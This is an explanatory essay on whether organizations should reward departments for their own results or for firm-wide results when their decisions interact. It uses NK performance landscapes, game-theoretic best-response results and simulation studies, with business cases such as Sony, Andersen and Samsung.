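# Firm-Wide and Unit-Level Rewards for Units Whose Decisions Interact

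## Departments, interacting decisions and rewards: the basic model

An organization with more decisions than one person can handle divides them among units such as departments, divisions or project teams. It judges each unit, and usually pays its members, on a measure of performance. The measure can cover the unit's own results (a unit-level reward), the whole organization's results (a firm-wide reward), or a mixture of the two. If each unit's best choice did not depend on what the others did, both rewards would favour the same choices. Choosing a reward becomes difficult when decisions are coupled, meaning that the value of one choice depends on how others are made.

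Sony had this difficulty in the early 2000s, when it owned both a major record label and a large consumer-electronics business. The electronics side gained if customers could move music freely between devices, but the music side wanted to stop them from copying it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Sony vs Sony* reports that, to placate the music side, Sony's electronics engineers built a "check-in/check-out" procedure into their portable players, which limited copies to three and made the players harder to use than competing ones. It also reports that Sony Music released a Celine Dion album whose copy protection made it unplayable on any computer, including Sony's. Rose (2003), in *The Civil War Inside Sony*, adds that the company's protection software did not allow transfers from one hard drive to another, and that Sony had no plans for a hard-disk Walkman while Apple was selling the iPod.

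Suppose the head of Sony's electronics division could drop the restrictions, and that doing so would raise player sales but reduce record sales. A manager paid on the division's profit would drop them, but one paid on Sony's total profit would do so only if the gain on players exceeded the loss on records. Should the firm reward each division for its own results or for those of the whole firm?

The link to reward was more direct at Andersen Worldwide, an accounting and consulting firm. *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) recounts how its audit partners in the 1980s and 1990s held back leads from the consulting arm, even where a referral would have been profitable for the firm as a whole. The partners wanted to book the revenue in their own division and feared for their reputations with clients, so pay was only part of the cause. Andersen looked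 for a scheme that would reward both good work within a division and referrals to the other, but it never found one, and the two businesses separated.

Firms still differ on whether to reward firm-wide or unit-level results. Apple ties its executives' bonuses to companywide results, and MacRumors' *Apple University Dean Shares Deep Dive Into Apple's Organizational Structure* (2020) links this to greater freedom in product decisions, because no single release is under its own financial pressure. Samsung Electronics and its unions agreed in May 2026 to fund a special bonus for the chip division with 10.5% of that division's operating profit, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급, 내년 주총 후 지급…3월 말~4월 초*. By July there was a 100-fold pay gap between chip and device workers, and the South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount*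 (2026) reported calls for "same company, same rights". Some critics want a company-wide bonus pool instead. Others object, as UCLA Luskin's *Samsung's Bonus Dispute Sparks Calls for Structural Reform* notes, that staff in loss-making chip businesses share in the payout, since the bonus is unit-level for the company as a whole but shared across businesses within the division. These complaints concern fairness and are not evidence of whether either division made worse decisions as a result, a question researchers have mostly studied with models.

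### The NK model

Most of this work uses a model from biology. Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to describe how genes jointly determine an organism's fitness (Chen and Tang, 2025, *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*). Chang and Harrington (2006), in *Agent-Based Models of Organizations*, survey its use for firms, where decisions replace genes and performance replaces fitness.

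A firm faces N yes-or-no decisions. One might be whether to raise the advertising budget and another whether to widen the product line. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, a complete set of choices is a string of N digits, and there are 2^N such strings. Decision i makes a contribution cᵢ to performance, which depends on how the firm resolves decision i and on how it resolves K other decisions that interact with it. The performance of the whole is the average of the contributions:

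V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The computer draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each combination of settings of a decision and its K partners, so each decision has 2^(K+1) possible contributions. These stay fixed once drawn and determine the performance of every possible combination of decisions. This mapping from combinations to performance is the performance landscape. Because any one landscape depends on chance, researchers generate many with the same pattern of interactions and average the results across them. Rivkin and Siggelkow use 1,000.

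A matrix records which decisions interact. An x in row i and column j means that decision j affects the contribution of decision i. Here are two patterns for six decisions, both from Chang and Harrington:

```
     Separate blocks            Fully connected

     1  2  3  4  5  6           1  2  3  4  5  6
1    x  x  x  .  .  .      1    x  x  x  x  x  x
2    x  x  x  .  .  .      2    x  x  x  x  x  x
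3    x  x  x  .  .  .      3    x  x  x  x  x  x
4    .  .  .  x  x  x      4    x  x  x  x  x  x
5    .  .  .  x  x  x      5    x  x  x  x  x  x
6    .  .  .  x  x  x      6    x  x  x  x  x  x
```

On the left, K is 2, and a department in charge of decisions 1 to 3 can ignore decisions 4 to 6. On the right, K is 5, and changing any decision alters all six contributions.

The model assumes that performance can be split into separate contributions from each decision, and that accountants can measure them. In real firms, people often dispute how to divide a joint profit between departments.

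### Local search and local peaks

*Bridging Contested Terrain* (Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo, 2002) uses 20 decisions, which give more than a million combinations, too many for any management to examine. Modellers usually assume local search instead, in which a manager considers alternatives that differ from the current combination in one decision and adopts a change if it looks better on the measure in use.

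Local search works perfectly when K is 0. Each contribution then depends on its own decision alone, so every decision has a better setting that stays better whatever happens elsewhere, and a series of single improvements leads to the best combination from any starting point. Interactions spoil this. Take an invented version of the Sony case with two decisions, whether the players restrict copying and whether the discs do. Let performance be 0.6 if both restrict it, 0.8 if neither does, and 0.4 or 0.3 if only one does. A firm that starts with both restrictions loses by lifting either one, although it would gain by lifting both. It is on a local peak, a combination that no single changed decision can improve even though a better one may exist further away. (Whether a firm actually stops there depends also on its structure and rewards, which determine its sticking points.)

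Schmiegelt and Krug (2013), in *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes*, set out how many local peaks to expect. In the fully connected case, a change to one decision redraws every contribution, so the performance values of different combinations are independent of one another. A combination has N neighbours that differ from it in one decision. It is a local peak if it has the highest value among itself and those neighbours, and since each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the highest, the chance is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N combinations in all, the expected number of peaks is

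2^N / (N + 1).

If the decisions instead fall into b separate blocks of m decisions each, the whole is at a local peak exactly when every block is at a peak of its own. The numbers of peaks in the blocks multiply, and the expected total is

2^N / (m + 1)^b.

| Pattern of interactions | Expected peaks, 6 decisions | Expected peaks, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Separate blocks (two of three; four of five) | 4 | about 809 |
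| Fully connected | about 9 | about 49,900 |

The problem in the middle row is easier than it looks. A unit that controls exactly one block of five faces only about five peaks on average, and it can search for the best one without regard to the other units. Real interactions rarely form such neat blocks, but Schmiegelt and Krug find that, for a given K, the average number of peaks depends only weakly on the pattern of interactions. The pattern does affect how much the number varies from one landscape to the next.

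Many of these peaks are poor places to stop. Chen and Tang cite a laboratory study of evolution in which only 74 of 514 local peaks had high fitness. Their own theorems concern large landscapes in which K grows in proportion to N. In these landscapes, the number of nearly best combinations that differ from each other in about half of their decisions grows exponentially with N. Close to the maximum, every path of small steps between such combinations includes a drop in performance. A firm that never accepts such a drop can therefore rule out the only routes from one good strategy to a better one.

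### Dividing the decisions and rewarding the units

Dosi and his co-authors distinguish between how a firm's decisions interact and how the firm divides them among units. The true decomposition is the grouping that matches the interactions; in the left-hand matrix above, it is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The working decomposition is the grouping the organization uses to divide the work. If the firm works with {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, decision 3 is in the wrong department, and whenever that department changes it, the value of decisions 1 and 2 changes for the other department. A working decomposition can also be too fine, with a separate manager for each of several decisions that belong together. In the fully connected case, every division is wrong because only the undivided whole matches the interactions.

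Dosi and colleagues assume that managers do not know the true decomposition, whereas some writers on modular design assume that they do. The first assumption seems safer for a firm working on anything new. A mistake in the working decomposition affects both which decisions a unit considers together and which results count as the unit's own.

Those results can be rewarded at three levels:

- For a single decision, the measure is its own contribution, cᵢ.
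- For a unit, it is the average of the contributions of the decisions the unit controls.
- For the whole firm, it is V.

Dosi and colleagues call the middle one a "team" or "block" reward. Machine-learning researchers use "team reward" for the firm-wide kind, which still causes confusion between the two literatures.

A firm chooses the level of reward separately from the division of work. A department may control only two decisions and still be judged on the performance of the whole firm. Suppose departments A and B each control three decisions and have results V_A and V_B, and firm performance is V = (V_A + V_B)/2. When A changes one of its decisions, firm performance changes by half the change in V_A plus half the change in V_B. Under a unit-level reward, A considers only the change in V_A. Firm-wide and unit-level rewards can therefore lead A to judge a change differently only if the change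 also affects V_B, which requires decisions in A to interact with decisions in B.

### The same set-up in machine learning

Computer scientists meet this problem when they train several programs to act together. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. When several agents act in the same setting, the designer can give them all one shared reward for the joint result or give each its own, just as a manager chooses between firm-wide and unit-level rewards. The two fields differ in their assumptions about goals and information. Chang and Harrington observe that researchers in distributed artificial intelligence are more interested in finding better solutions to problems than in explaining organizations, and commonly assume that the agents'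 goals coincide with the organization's. A department in the NK simulations also sees exactly how a proposed change would affect its measure, whereas a learning agent usually has to infer this from noisy experience while the other agents change their behaviour too.

### What a reward changes

Rewards influence both which changes an organization keeps and how hard people work, but theories of the firm have tended to address one and neglect the other. Dosi and colleagues illustrate this with two delegations from Mars, each of which reads only one side's books and then reports on what firms are. The delegation that has read the economics of incentives describes places where cunning people play elaborate games under rules meant to limit the harm they do, and it hardly mentions what the firms produce. The delegation that has read the work on problem-solving describes at length steel, computers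 and processes that no one person fully understands, but says almost nothing about conflicts of interest.

The basic NK simulations belong with the second delegation. Managers in them search equally hard under any reward, and the reward affects only which proposals they accept. These models therefore cannot show how rewards affect effort, so they cannot test the familiar worry that people who share a reward with thousands of others will free-ride on their colleagues' work.

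Even if we consider only which changes survive, a reward can help in one respect and hurt in another. Improvement speed is how quickly the performance of the whole firm rises. Rivkin and Siggelkow measure it by recording each firm's V in every period as a percentage of the best value on its landscape. Search breadth is the number of different combinations a firm tries before it settles. A firm can improve fast but search narrowly if it climbs straight up the nearest peak and stays there.

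Joint coherence is the degree to which the units' changes serve one common objective and do not undo one another. It is low when one department's improvement damages a second department's results, the second responds with a change that damages the first, and the cycle repeats. A firm-wide reward removes the conflict of aims, but it guarantees progress only if the units judge changes correctly and move one at a time, since two changes that are each good alone may be bad together. Coherence also does not ensure high performance, because units in perfect agreement can all stop on the same low peak.

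Learning speed is how much experience a unit needs to tell good actions from bad ones when feedback is noisy. The number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the variance of its reward. Suppose ten units' results fluctuate independently and by equal amounts. The firm's total then has ten times the variance of one unit's result, so a unit that sees only the total needs about ten times as many trials to detect the same gain from its own action. Rewarding the unit on its own results removes the other nine units' noise, but also removes any information about how its action affects them.

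## How a reward decides which changes are kept

Without noise, a unit keeps a proposed change if the measure it is rewarded on rises, so the reward works as an acceptance rule. Two firms with the same departments and the same ideas can end up with different strategies because they kept different proposals.

Dosi and colleagues print a table of random contributions for six decisions, small enough to check by hand. The true blocks are again {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Unit A has decisions 1 and 2 and unit B has the rest, so decision 3 is again in the wrong unit. The table below gives the contributions of the first three decisions in each of their eight combinations. The last column gives the whole firm's performance when decisions 4 to 6 are all 0 and contribute 0.99, 0.83 and 0.35.

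| Decisions 1–3 | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Unit A's average | Firm performance V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.510 | 0.638 |
| 001 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| 010 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| 011 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.605 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.370 | 0.515 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.582 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.595 | 0.655 |
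| 111 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.760 | 0.680 |

The best of all 64 combinations is 111000, at 0.680.

### One proposal under three rewards

The firm starts at 000000, and unit A proposes switching both of its decisions, which would give 110000. Under a firm-wide reward, A keeps the change because V rises from 0.638 to 0.655. (The paper gives 0.667 for 110000, apparently because the calculation left decision 3's contribution at 0.64, although switching A's two decisions lowers it to 0.57.) Under a unit-level reward, A also keeps the change, because its own average rises from 0.510 to 0.595.

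Now suppose each decision has its own manager, rewarded only for that decision's contribution. Each manager judges the proposed combination on the assumption that the other will switch. Decision 1 would contribute 0.55 instead of 0.29, so its manager switches. Decision 2 would contribute 0.64 instead of 0.73, so its manager does not. The firm ends up at 100000, a combination nobody proposed, and V falls to 0.515. Decision 2 now contributes only 0.33, so its manager has lost 0.40 after rejecting a change that would have lost 0.09.

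### What a unit leaves out

If a change alters the total contribution of A's decisions by Δ_A and that of B's decisions by Δ_B, then V changes by (Δ_A + Δ_B)/6. A unit-level reward leaves out the other unit's part, so a unit misjudges a change only when the effect on the other unit is opposite in sign to the effect on itself and larger in magnitude.

This happens to B at 000000. If B switches decision 3 on, that decision's contribution falls from 0.64 to 0.47 and B's other contributions don't change. B's total would fall by 0.17, so B keeps decision 3 off. But the switch would have raised A's total by 0.33 and V from 0.638 to 0.665. Andersen's audit partners did much the same with their consulting leads.

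If the firm starts at 001000 instead, B makes the reverse switch and gains 0.17, while A loses 0.33 and V falls from 0.665 to 0.638. The two errors always come in pairs, because a unit that refuses a helpful change would accept its harmful reversal. The firm's starting point determines which error occurs.

Unit A also rejects changes that would help the firm. At 001000, switching decision 2 on would raise decision 3's contribution by 0.20 but lower A's by 0.14, so A refuses and the firm stays at 0.665 instead of rising to 0.675.

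There are twelve possible single switches between the eight combinations in the table, ignoring direction, and the units misjudge three of them. They misjudge none of the switches of decisions 4 to 6, whose partners are all inside B. The three errors are few but damaging. Under a firm-wide reward with one-decision steps, a firm at 000000 moves through 001000 and 011000 to the best combination, 111000. Under unit-level rewards, B refuses the first of these steps and A would refuse the second. A firm that started at 111000 would not stay there either, because B can raise decision 3's contribution from 0.39 to 0.57 by switching it off. A then loses 0.33, and V drops to 0.655.

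A firm-wide reward avoids these errors only if units can measure their effects on other units. Suppose A's bonus depends on V, but A assumes that its changes don't affect B's results. A then estimates the change in V as Δ_A/6, which is positive exactly when Δ_A is positive, so it keeps the same changes as it would under a unit-level reward. The miscalculated 0.667 is partly an error of this kind, but it did no harm because the true figure was also an improvement.

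### Where the changes stop

Rivkin and Siggelkow define an organizational sticking point as a configuration of choices that the firm will not leave. They give two ways in which one can arise. The managers may have run out of alternatives they know of and prefer, or they may know of some but be unable to find one acceptable to everyone who has to agree. With one-decision steps, the definition works out as follows for each reward:

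- Under a firm-wide reward, a combination is a sticking point if no single switch raises V. These are the local peaks of the landscape.
- Under unit-level rewards, it is a sticking point if no unit can raise its own average by switching one of its own decisions.
- Under single-decision rewards, it is a sticking point if no decision would contribute more when switched, with the others held still.

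Applying these definitions to all 64 combinations in the example gives very different lists.

| Reward | Sticking points, with firm performance |
|---|---|
| Firm-wide | 111000 (0.680), 111101 (0.653), 111011 (0.618) |
| Unit-level | 110000 (0.655), 000000 (0.638), 110101 (0.628), 000101 (0.612), 110011 (0.593), 000011 (0.577) |
| Single-decision | none |

The firm-wide list shows that this reward can leave a firm stuck below the best combination. A firm at 111101 could reach that combination by switching off decision 6 and then decision 4. The first switch would lower V by less than 0.002 and the second would then raise it by 0.028, but the firm rejects the first and so never makes the second. Unit B would also reject the first switch under a unit-level reward, because it lowers B's own total by 0.01. Both decisions belong to B and interact only with B's other decisions, so no conflict with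 A can move the firm off this peak.

This trap disappears when units can change any number of their own decisions at once, a case Dosi and colleagues also consider. In the six-decision example, B could then switch decisions 4 and 6 together, and the only sticking point left would be 111000 under a firm-wide reward and 110000 under unit-level rewards. The remaining gap, 0.680 against 0.655, comes entirely from decision 3, which B still sets to suit itself because wider search doesn't make it consider effects on the rest of the firm.

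An acceptance rule can also depend on another unit's results. Dosi and colleagues let one unit veto any change by another that would lower the first unit's results. If A had this power, it would block B's move away from 111000, which would cut A's average from 0.760 to 0.595, and the firm would keep its best combination. The veto would also keep the firm at 001000, where A would block B's switch and wants no change of its own. It would not help a firm at 000000, because a veto cannot make B propose a change that B dislikes.

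In this example, unit-level rewards produce six sticking points and the firm-wide reward three, although Rivkin and Siggelkow describe decentralized firms, whose departments act on their own results, as less likely to become stuck than integrated ones. The expected numbers suggest that the printed table is an unusual draw. Two separate blocks of three decisions have 4 local peaks on average, and therefore 4 sticking points under a firm-wide reward. Under unit-level rewards, a combination is a sticking point only if A's current result is the best of three (itself and two single switches), decision 3's contribution is the better of two, and the setting of decisions 4 to 6 is the best of four. With 64 combinations, the expected number is 64 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 2.7.

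The difference grows when everything interacts. One of the arrangements that Rivkin and Siggelkow simulate has eight fully connected decisions, split between two departments of four. Under the firm-wide reward, there are on average 256/9, or about 28, sticking points, one for each local peak. Under unit-level rewards, a sticking point requires each department's result to be the best of five, so the average falls to 256/25, or about 10. With a separate manager for every decision, each contribution need only be the better of two, and the average is 1 however many decisions there are. Since some landscapes have more than one sticking point, others must have none, as in the example.

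Having fewer sticking points can help a firm in some circumstances, but a firm with none cannot keep a good combination of decisions once it finds one.

### Why a common objective rules out cycles

In this example, the six decisions start at 000000, and only decisions 1 and 2 can change. The manager of each looks only at that decision's contribution.

| Change | Effect on the contribution of the decision that moves | Firm performance V |
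|---|---|---|
| 000000 → 100000 | decision 1: 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.638 → 0.515 |
| 100000 → 110000 | decision 2: 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.515 → 0.655 |
| 110000 → 010000 | decision 1: 0.55 → 0.74 | 0.655 → 0.563 |
| 010000 → 000000 | decision 2: 0.19 → 0.73 | 0.563 → 0.638 |

Every change is a real improvement for the manager who makes it, and the gains over one circuit add up to 1.16, yet the firm ends up where it began. This happens because manager 1 always wants the opposite setting from manager 2, while manager 2 always wants the same setting as manager 1. Each circuit also takes the firm through 110000, which is better than its starting point, but the firm doesn't stay there. If the manager of decision 3 also makes changes, the route is different but the movement never ends, because there is no sticking point. This is a pure case of low joint coherence, since each manager's improvement undoes another's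 even though nobody has made a measurement error.

The firm cannot cycle between combinations if the managers judge changes by V, measure it accurately and act one at a time. Each accepted change then raises V, so the firm can never return to an earlier combination, which would have a lower V. With 64 combinations, the firm must stop after at most 63 changes.

The condition that managers move one at a time matters because two managers with the same firm-wide reward can otherwise cycle forever. Suppose the managers of decisions 1 and 2 have this reward and the firm starts at 010000, where V is 0.563. Manager 1 sees that switching decision 1 on would raise V to 0.655, and manager 2 sees that switching decision 2 off would raise it to 0.638. If both act at the same moment, the firm moves to 100000, where V is 0.515. From there each manager again sees a switch that would raise V, and if both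 act, the firm returns to 010000. The two can repeat this indefinitely if the other decisions stay fixed, but taking turns would be enough to stop them.

The general version of the argument comes from game theory, where a combination of choices is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) explain in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* that players who take turns to improve their payoffs always reach such an equilibrium in a potential game. In a potential game, a single quantity, the potential, rises by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player has just moved. Under a firm-wide reward, V is the potential. The players' payoffs can differ, provided their gains all track one quantity. Players can also settle without a potential. In the six-decision example, units A and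 B eventually stop changing their decisions under unit-level rewards from any starting point, though never at the best combination.

Mimun and colleagues then study typical games by drawing player A's payoff at random for every pair of choices. Player B's payoff equals A's with probability p and is otherwise drawn independently. The players take turns, each picking the best reply to the other's current choice. At p = 1, they always reach an equilibrium. As the number of options grows, the probability that they reach an equilibrium approaches 1 for any fixed p above 0, but approaches 0 at p = 0.

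Two departments in a fully connected NK problem are playing this game if each can consider every setting of its own decisions. A firm-wide reward corresponds to p = 1. Unit-level rewards correspond to p = 0, since in that problem the two departments' results are independent of each other. If department A has K_A options and department B has K_B, the expected number of equilibria is

p × K_A K_B / (K_A + K_B − 1) + (1 − p).

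If each department makes ten binary decisions, it has 1,024 options. The formula then gives an average of about 512 equilibria under a firm-wide reward and 1 under unit-level rewards. A firm-wide reward guarantees that the firm will stop changing its decisions, but it may stop at any of hundreds of equilibria that are worse than the best one.

The theorem does not quite show that a very small share of common reward is enough to end the cycling. In the model, p is the share of combinations in which the two players have exactly the same payoff, whereas a bonus could put a small weight on firm-wide results in every combination. The result for p = 0 also depends on players jumping to their best reply. Mimun and colleagues cite earlier work by Amiet and co-authors showing that players who accept any improvement, as managers in the NK simulations do, reach an equilibrium whenever one exists. But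 in large games with independent payoffs, the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of these games have none, and departments in them can never settle, however they choose their improvements.

### How long units disturb one another

These results describe where the changes end, but how long they take to get there is harder to say when interests conflict. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) counts the cycles in two-player games with common, opposed and independent interests, but leaves open how long it takes to reach a cycle or an equilibrium. The best evidence on timing comes from simulations, the earliest of which were about biology.

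Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, simulated species that evolve together. When a frog develops a sticky tongue, the fly's landscape changes, so the fly's existing traits become less useful and slippery feet become more useful. The model extends the NK model, in which each trait interacts with K others of the same species, by having each trait also interact with C traits of each species it meets. The species take turns trying a random mutation and keep it if it raises their own fitness, given the current state of the others. This rule is equivalent to a unit-level reward, and *Conformity* (2025) uses the same set-up for an organization, with unit managers in place of species and tasks in place of traits.

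In Kauffman and Johnsen's model, the species either reach a state in which none can improve alone or keep changing. In one run with eight species of 24 traits each, average fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. There were long quiet periods, which ended when a change in one species set off a burst of changes in others. All the species stopped changing after about 1,600 generations.

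Kauffman and Johnsen then ran 100 pairs of species for each of many settings of K and C, and found a rough dividing line at K = C. Pairs settled quickly when K was larger, meaning that most interactions were inside the species, but took a very long time to settle when C was larger. A larger K speeds up settling because it creates more local peaks, so a species is more likely to be on one when its partner is too. More closely coupled species had lower fitness while they were still changing. At the two higher levels of coupling they tried, pairs that had settled were fitter than pairs that had not.

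How a firm divides work among its units determines which interactions count as internal. In the six-decision example, decision 3 belongs to unit B but interacts only with two decisions in unit A, so all its interactions count toward C and none toward K. Moving it to unit A would end every disturbance between the units without changing the performance landscape.

It is less clear whether a firm should want to end all these disturbances. *Divide to Coordinate* (Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson, 1994) reports that splitting a hard problem among subsystems that each optimize selfishly can improve the performance of the whole, and that the best divisions often lie near the border between order and chaos. *Balancing Search and Stability* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2003) argues similarly that an organization must search broadly for good decisions and also settle on them once it finds them. Disturbances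 provide the search because they can move a firm off a poor peak.

Unit-level rewards can also move the firm to a worse set of decisions. In the six-decision example, the firm starts again at 111101, where it got stuck under the firm-wide reward, but each decision now has its own manager and its own reward. The manager of decision 5 switches it, which adds 0.01 to that decision's contribution but lowers the firm's performance by 0.15. The manager of decision 4 responds by switching that decision too. Decisions 4 to 6 then settle at 011, the worst of the three settings at which a firm-wide reward could have left them, while decisions 1 to 3 never settle.

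## Speed of improvement and breadth of search in simulated firms

Whether disturbances between departments help a firm depends partly on how long the firm has to search. Rivkin and Siggelkow followed simulated firms that each had eight yes-or-no decisions to make over time. An integrated firm gives all eight to one department, which judges changes by the whole firm's performance. A decentralized firm gives four to each of two departments, and each department judges changes by the average contribution of its own four. A hierarchical firm also has two departments, but a chief executive chooses among the combinations of their proposals.

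In each period, every department manager looks at a few random alternatives that each differ from the current choices in one decision. In the integrated and decentralized firms, the manager adopts the best alternative if it beats the current choices on the measure in use. All the firms start from the same random combination and search for 200 periods, and Rivkin and Siggelkow average the results over 1,000 landscapes. In fully connected landscapes of this size, a random combination performs at 0.5 on average and the best of the 256 combinations at about 0.78, so the firms start at roughly 64% of the maximum.

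### One department or two

When all eight decisions interact, the integrated firm performs better at first, but the decentralized firm later overtakes it. The decentralized firm starts slowly because each department makes changes that hurt the other's results. The integrated firm rejects any change that lowers firm performance, even temporarily, so it improves faster but soon gets stuck on a local peak.

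When no decisions interact, the decentralized firm improves faster early on, because its two departments can each make an improvement in the same period without lowering the other's performance. Both firms end up on the same peak, since there is only one.

Rivkin and Siggelkow attribute the decentralized firm's late lead to its broader search, but the number and quality of its sticking points also help explain it. Firm performance is the average of eight random contributions, and its standard deviation across combinations is about 0.10. A local peak is the best of nine combinations and averages about 0.65. Under unit-level rewards, each department's result need only be the best of five, but it varies more because it is the average of only four contributions. As a result, firm performance at the average sticking point is about 0.67.

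| Arrangement | Expected sticking points | Average performance at a sticking point |
|---|---|---|
| One department, firm-wide reward | 28 | 0.65 |
| Two departments, firm-wide reward | 28 | 0.65 |
| Two departments, unit-level rewards | 10 | 0.67 |

Firms reach some sticking points more often than others, so these averages do not predict where a firm will finish. But the decentralized firm has fewer sticking points, and they are slightly better on average.

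The integrated and decentralized firms differ in both structure and evaluation criterion. The decentralized firm divides its decisions between two managers, can make two changes in a period, and uses unit-level rewards. Rivkin and Siggelkow's comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference in results comes from the reward. But in the middle row of the table, two departments with a firm-wide reward have the same sticking points as the integrated firm, so the drop from 28 to 10 comes entirely from the reward.

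The structure affects how the firm searches before it stops. If both departments make a change in the same period, the firm ends up with a combination that neither department evaluated, and in a fully connected landscape such combinations perform at only 0.5 on average. These simultaneous changes slow the firm's improvement but also widen its search, and they would happen under a firm-wide reward too.

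The best performer in the fully connected case was a firm that operated as decentralized for 50 periods and then became integrated.

### Changing only the reward

In Rivkin and Siggelkow's earlier model, published in 2003, the reward can vary while the departments stay the same. As Chang and Harrington describe it, two managers control three decisions each. Each manager ranks a fixed number of alternatives by their own department's contribution plus a weight times the other department's contribution. The weight is 0 under a unit-level reward and 1 under a firm-wide reward. The managers send their favourite proposals to a chief executive. A passive chief executive approves everything, which makes the firm decentralized in practice, while an active one picks the combination with the highest firm performance.

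*Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) reports that simulations of this kind generally show faster improvement under firm-wide rewards, because managers stop blocking alternatives that help the firm at their own expense. They also stop pursuing changes that help their department but hurt the firm.

Harmful changes of this sort become more common as the firm improves. Take two departments of four decisions each in a fully connected landscape. At a random starting point, a change that raises department A's result is equally likely to raise or lower department B's. If it lowers B's result, the loss is larger than A's gain half the time, so one in four of the changes that help A would reduce firm performance. If both departments have already reached a result of 0.65, any change by A replaces B's result with a random one that averages 0.5, and about seven in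 ten of the changes that help A would reduce firm performance.

Without an active chief executive, A makes these changes and the firm's performance falls. An active chief executive rejects the changes when A proposes them, but the firm still goes a period without improving. A firm-wide reward saves time in both cases.

Chang and Harrington report that firm-wide rewards for managers and an active chief executive work better together, and Rivkin and Siggelkow found limits to the view that managers who care about the whole firm have less need of a chief executive. A manager with a firm-wide reward still controls only some of the decisions, has only partial information, and evaluates each change as if the other department were changing nothing. An active chief executive compares combinations of proposals and so prevents the departments from making conflicting changes. The managers' firm-wide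 reward, in turn, gives the chief executive proposals worth combining.

How much the chief executive helps depends on how densely the decisions interact. When there are no interactions, there is nothing to coordinate, and central review makes the firm slower to adapt. With a moderate number of interactions, central review raises performance. With many interactions, the firm does better in the long run if the managers decide for themselves, because a chief executive who accepts only improvements leaves the firm on one of the many poor peaks. Chang and Harrington note that receiving more proposals from each department solves this problem, but having a more capable chief executive, who can compare more combinations, does not.

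More capable managers do not always help the firm either. In a complex environment without an active chief executive, managers who can consider larger changes to their own decisions may undermine the other department's progress, and the firm keeps changing its decisions without improving much. With central review, the managers' greater ability helps the firm again.

The chief executive's own reward can create a conflict as well. Blanco-Fernández simulated firms with twelve decisions and three departments, in which employees earn rewards for short-term departmental results and the chief executive considers their own pay over a horizon that varies between firms. In every task environment in the study, performance rose fastest and reached the highest level when the chief executive's horizon was as short as the employees'. This conflict is about time rather than whose results count, but in both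 cases one person selects proposals by one standard and another judges them by a different one.

### What department heads can withhold, block or do alone

The effect of a reward also depends on the powers managers have. In *Speed and Search* (2005), Siggelkow and Rivkin identify four powers of department heads, who may withhold information about their options, control the agenda, veto firm-wide alternatives, or act without anyone's consent. Siggelkow and Rivkin argue that conventional advice about organizations sometimes fails because it neglects these powers. For example, giving department heads more capacity to process information can slow the firm's improvement and narrow its search.

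The 2006 simulation of hierarchical firms shows how the power to withhold options has this effect. Each department head must send the chief executive two proposals every period, one of which may be to change nothing. Suppose a department has four possible switches, two that would raise its own result and two that would lower it. A head who examines all four sends the two that would raise the department's result, and the chief executive never sees the others, even if one of them would be best for the firm. A head who examines only one switch, chosen at random, has to send it along with the option of no change, so over many periods the chief executive sees all four.

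Rivkin and Siggelkow varied the number of switches each head examined from one to four, with all decisions interacting. Average performance fell as the number rose. Firms whose heads examined one switch had fewer sticking points and adopted about twice as many different combinations over 200 periods as firms whose heads examined four. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006) likewise conclude in *When exploration backfires* that more exploration at lower levels can reduce exploration by the firm as a whole, and that this harms performance where broad search is needed. In some settings, performance is instead best at an intermediate amount of low-level exploration, because heads who examine more options also miss fewer good ones.

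In this design, a head who examines only one switch behaves the same under either reward, because there is nothing to select. The chief executive eventually compares the current combination with all eight single switches and all sixteen pairs that take one switch from each department, so a sticking point must be the best of 25 combinations. There are about 10 sticking points on average, and their average performance is about 0.70, higher than for any arrangement in the table above.

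A firm-wide reward does not fully restore this breadth when heads examine all four switches. They no longer hide a switch that would help the firm by itself. But at a local peak, any switch made alone lowers firm performance, so each head sends the option of no change and the least harmful switch, and screens out switches that would help only if the other department changed too. The chief executive can then test only one of the sixteen possible pairs of switches. Such a firm has about 26 sticking points with an average performance of about 0.66, hardly better than the integrated firm.

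A department head who controls the agenda could bring forward a change that suits the department before the firm has considered a better one. A firm-wide reward removes the reason to do so. It also leads a head with a veto to block only changes that appear to lower firm performance. It stops heads who can act alone from knowingly making changes that damage the firm, although their simultaneous changes can still conflict. If department heads had none of these powers and passed every option upward, their rewards would not affect which changes the firm kept.

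Passing every proposal up to senior management is rarely practical. Whirlpool, the appliance maker, asked for "innovation from everywhere and everyone" in 1999, and Rivkin and Siggelkow point out that its nine-person executive committee could hardly have read unfiltered proposals from 68,000 employees. They suggest asking each department for a range of very different proposals, particularly after the firm has rejected earlier ones. They also suggest rewarding department heads for their effect on the firm, but warn that this weakens the incentive to perform well within the department and that the heads would need costly information about the rest of the firm.

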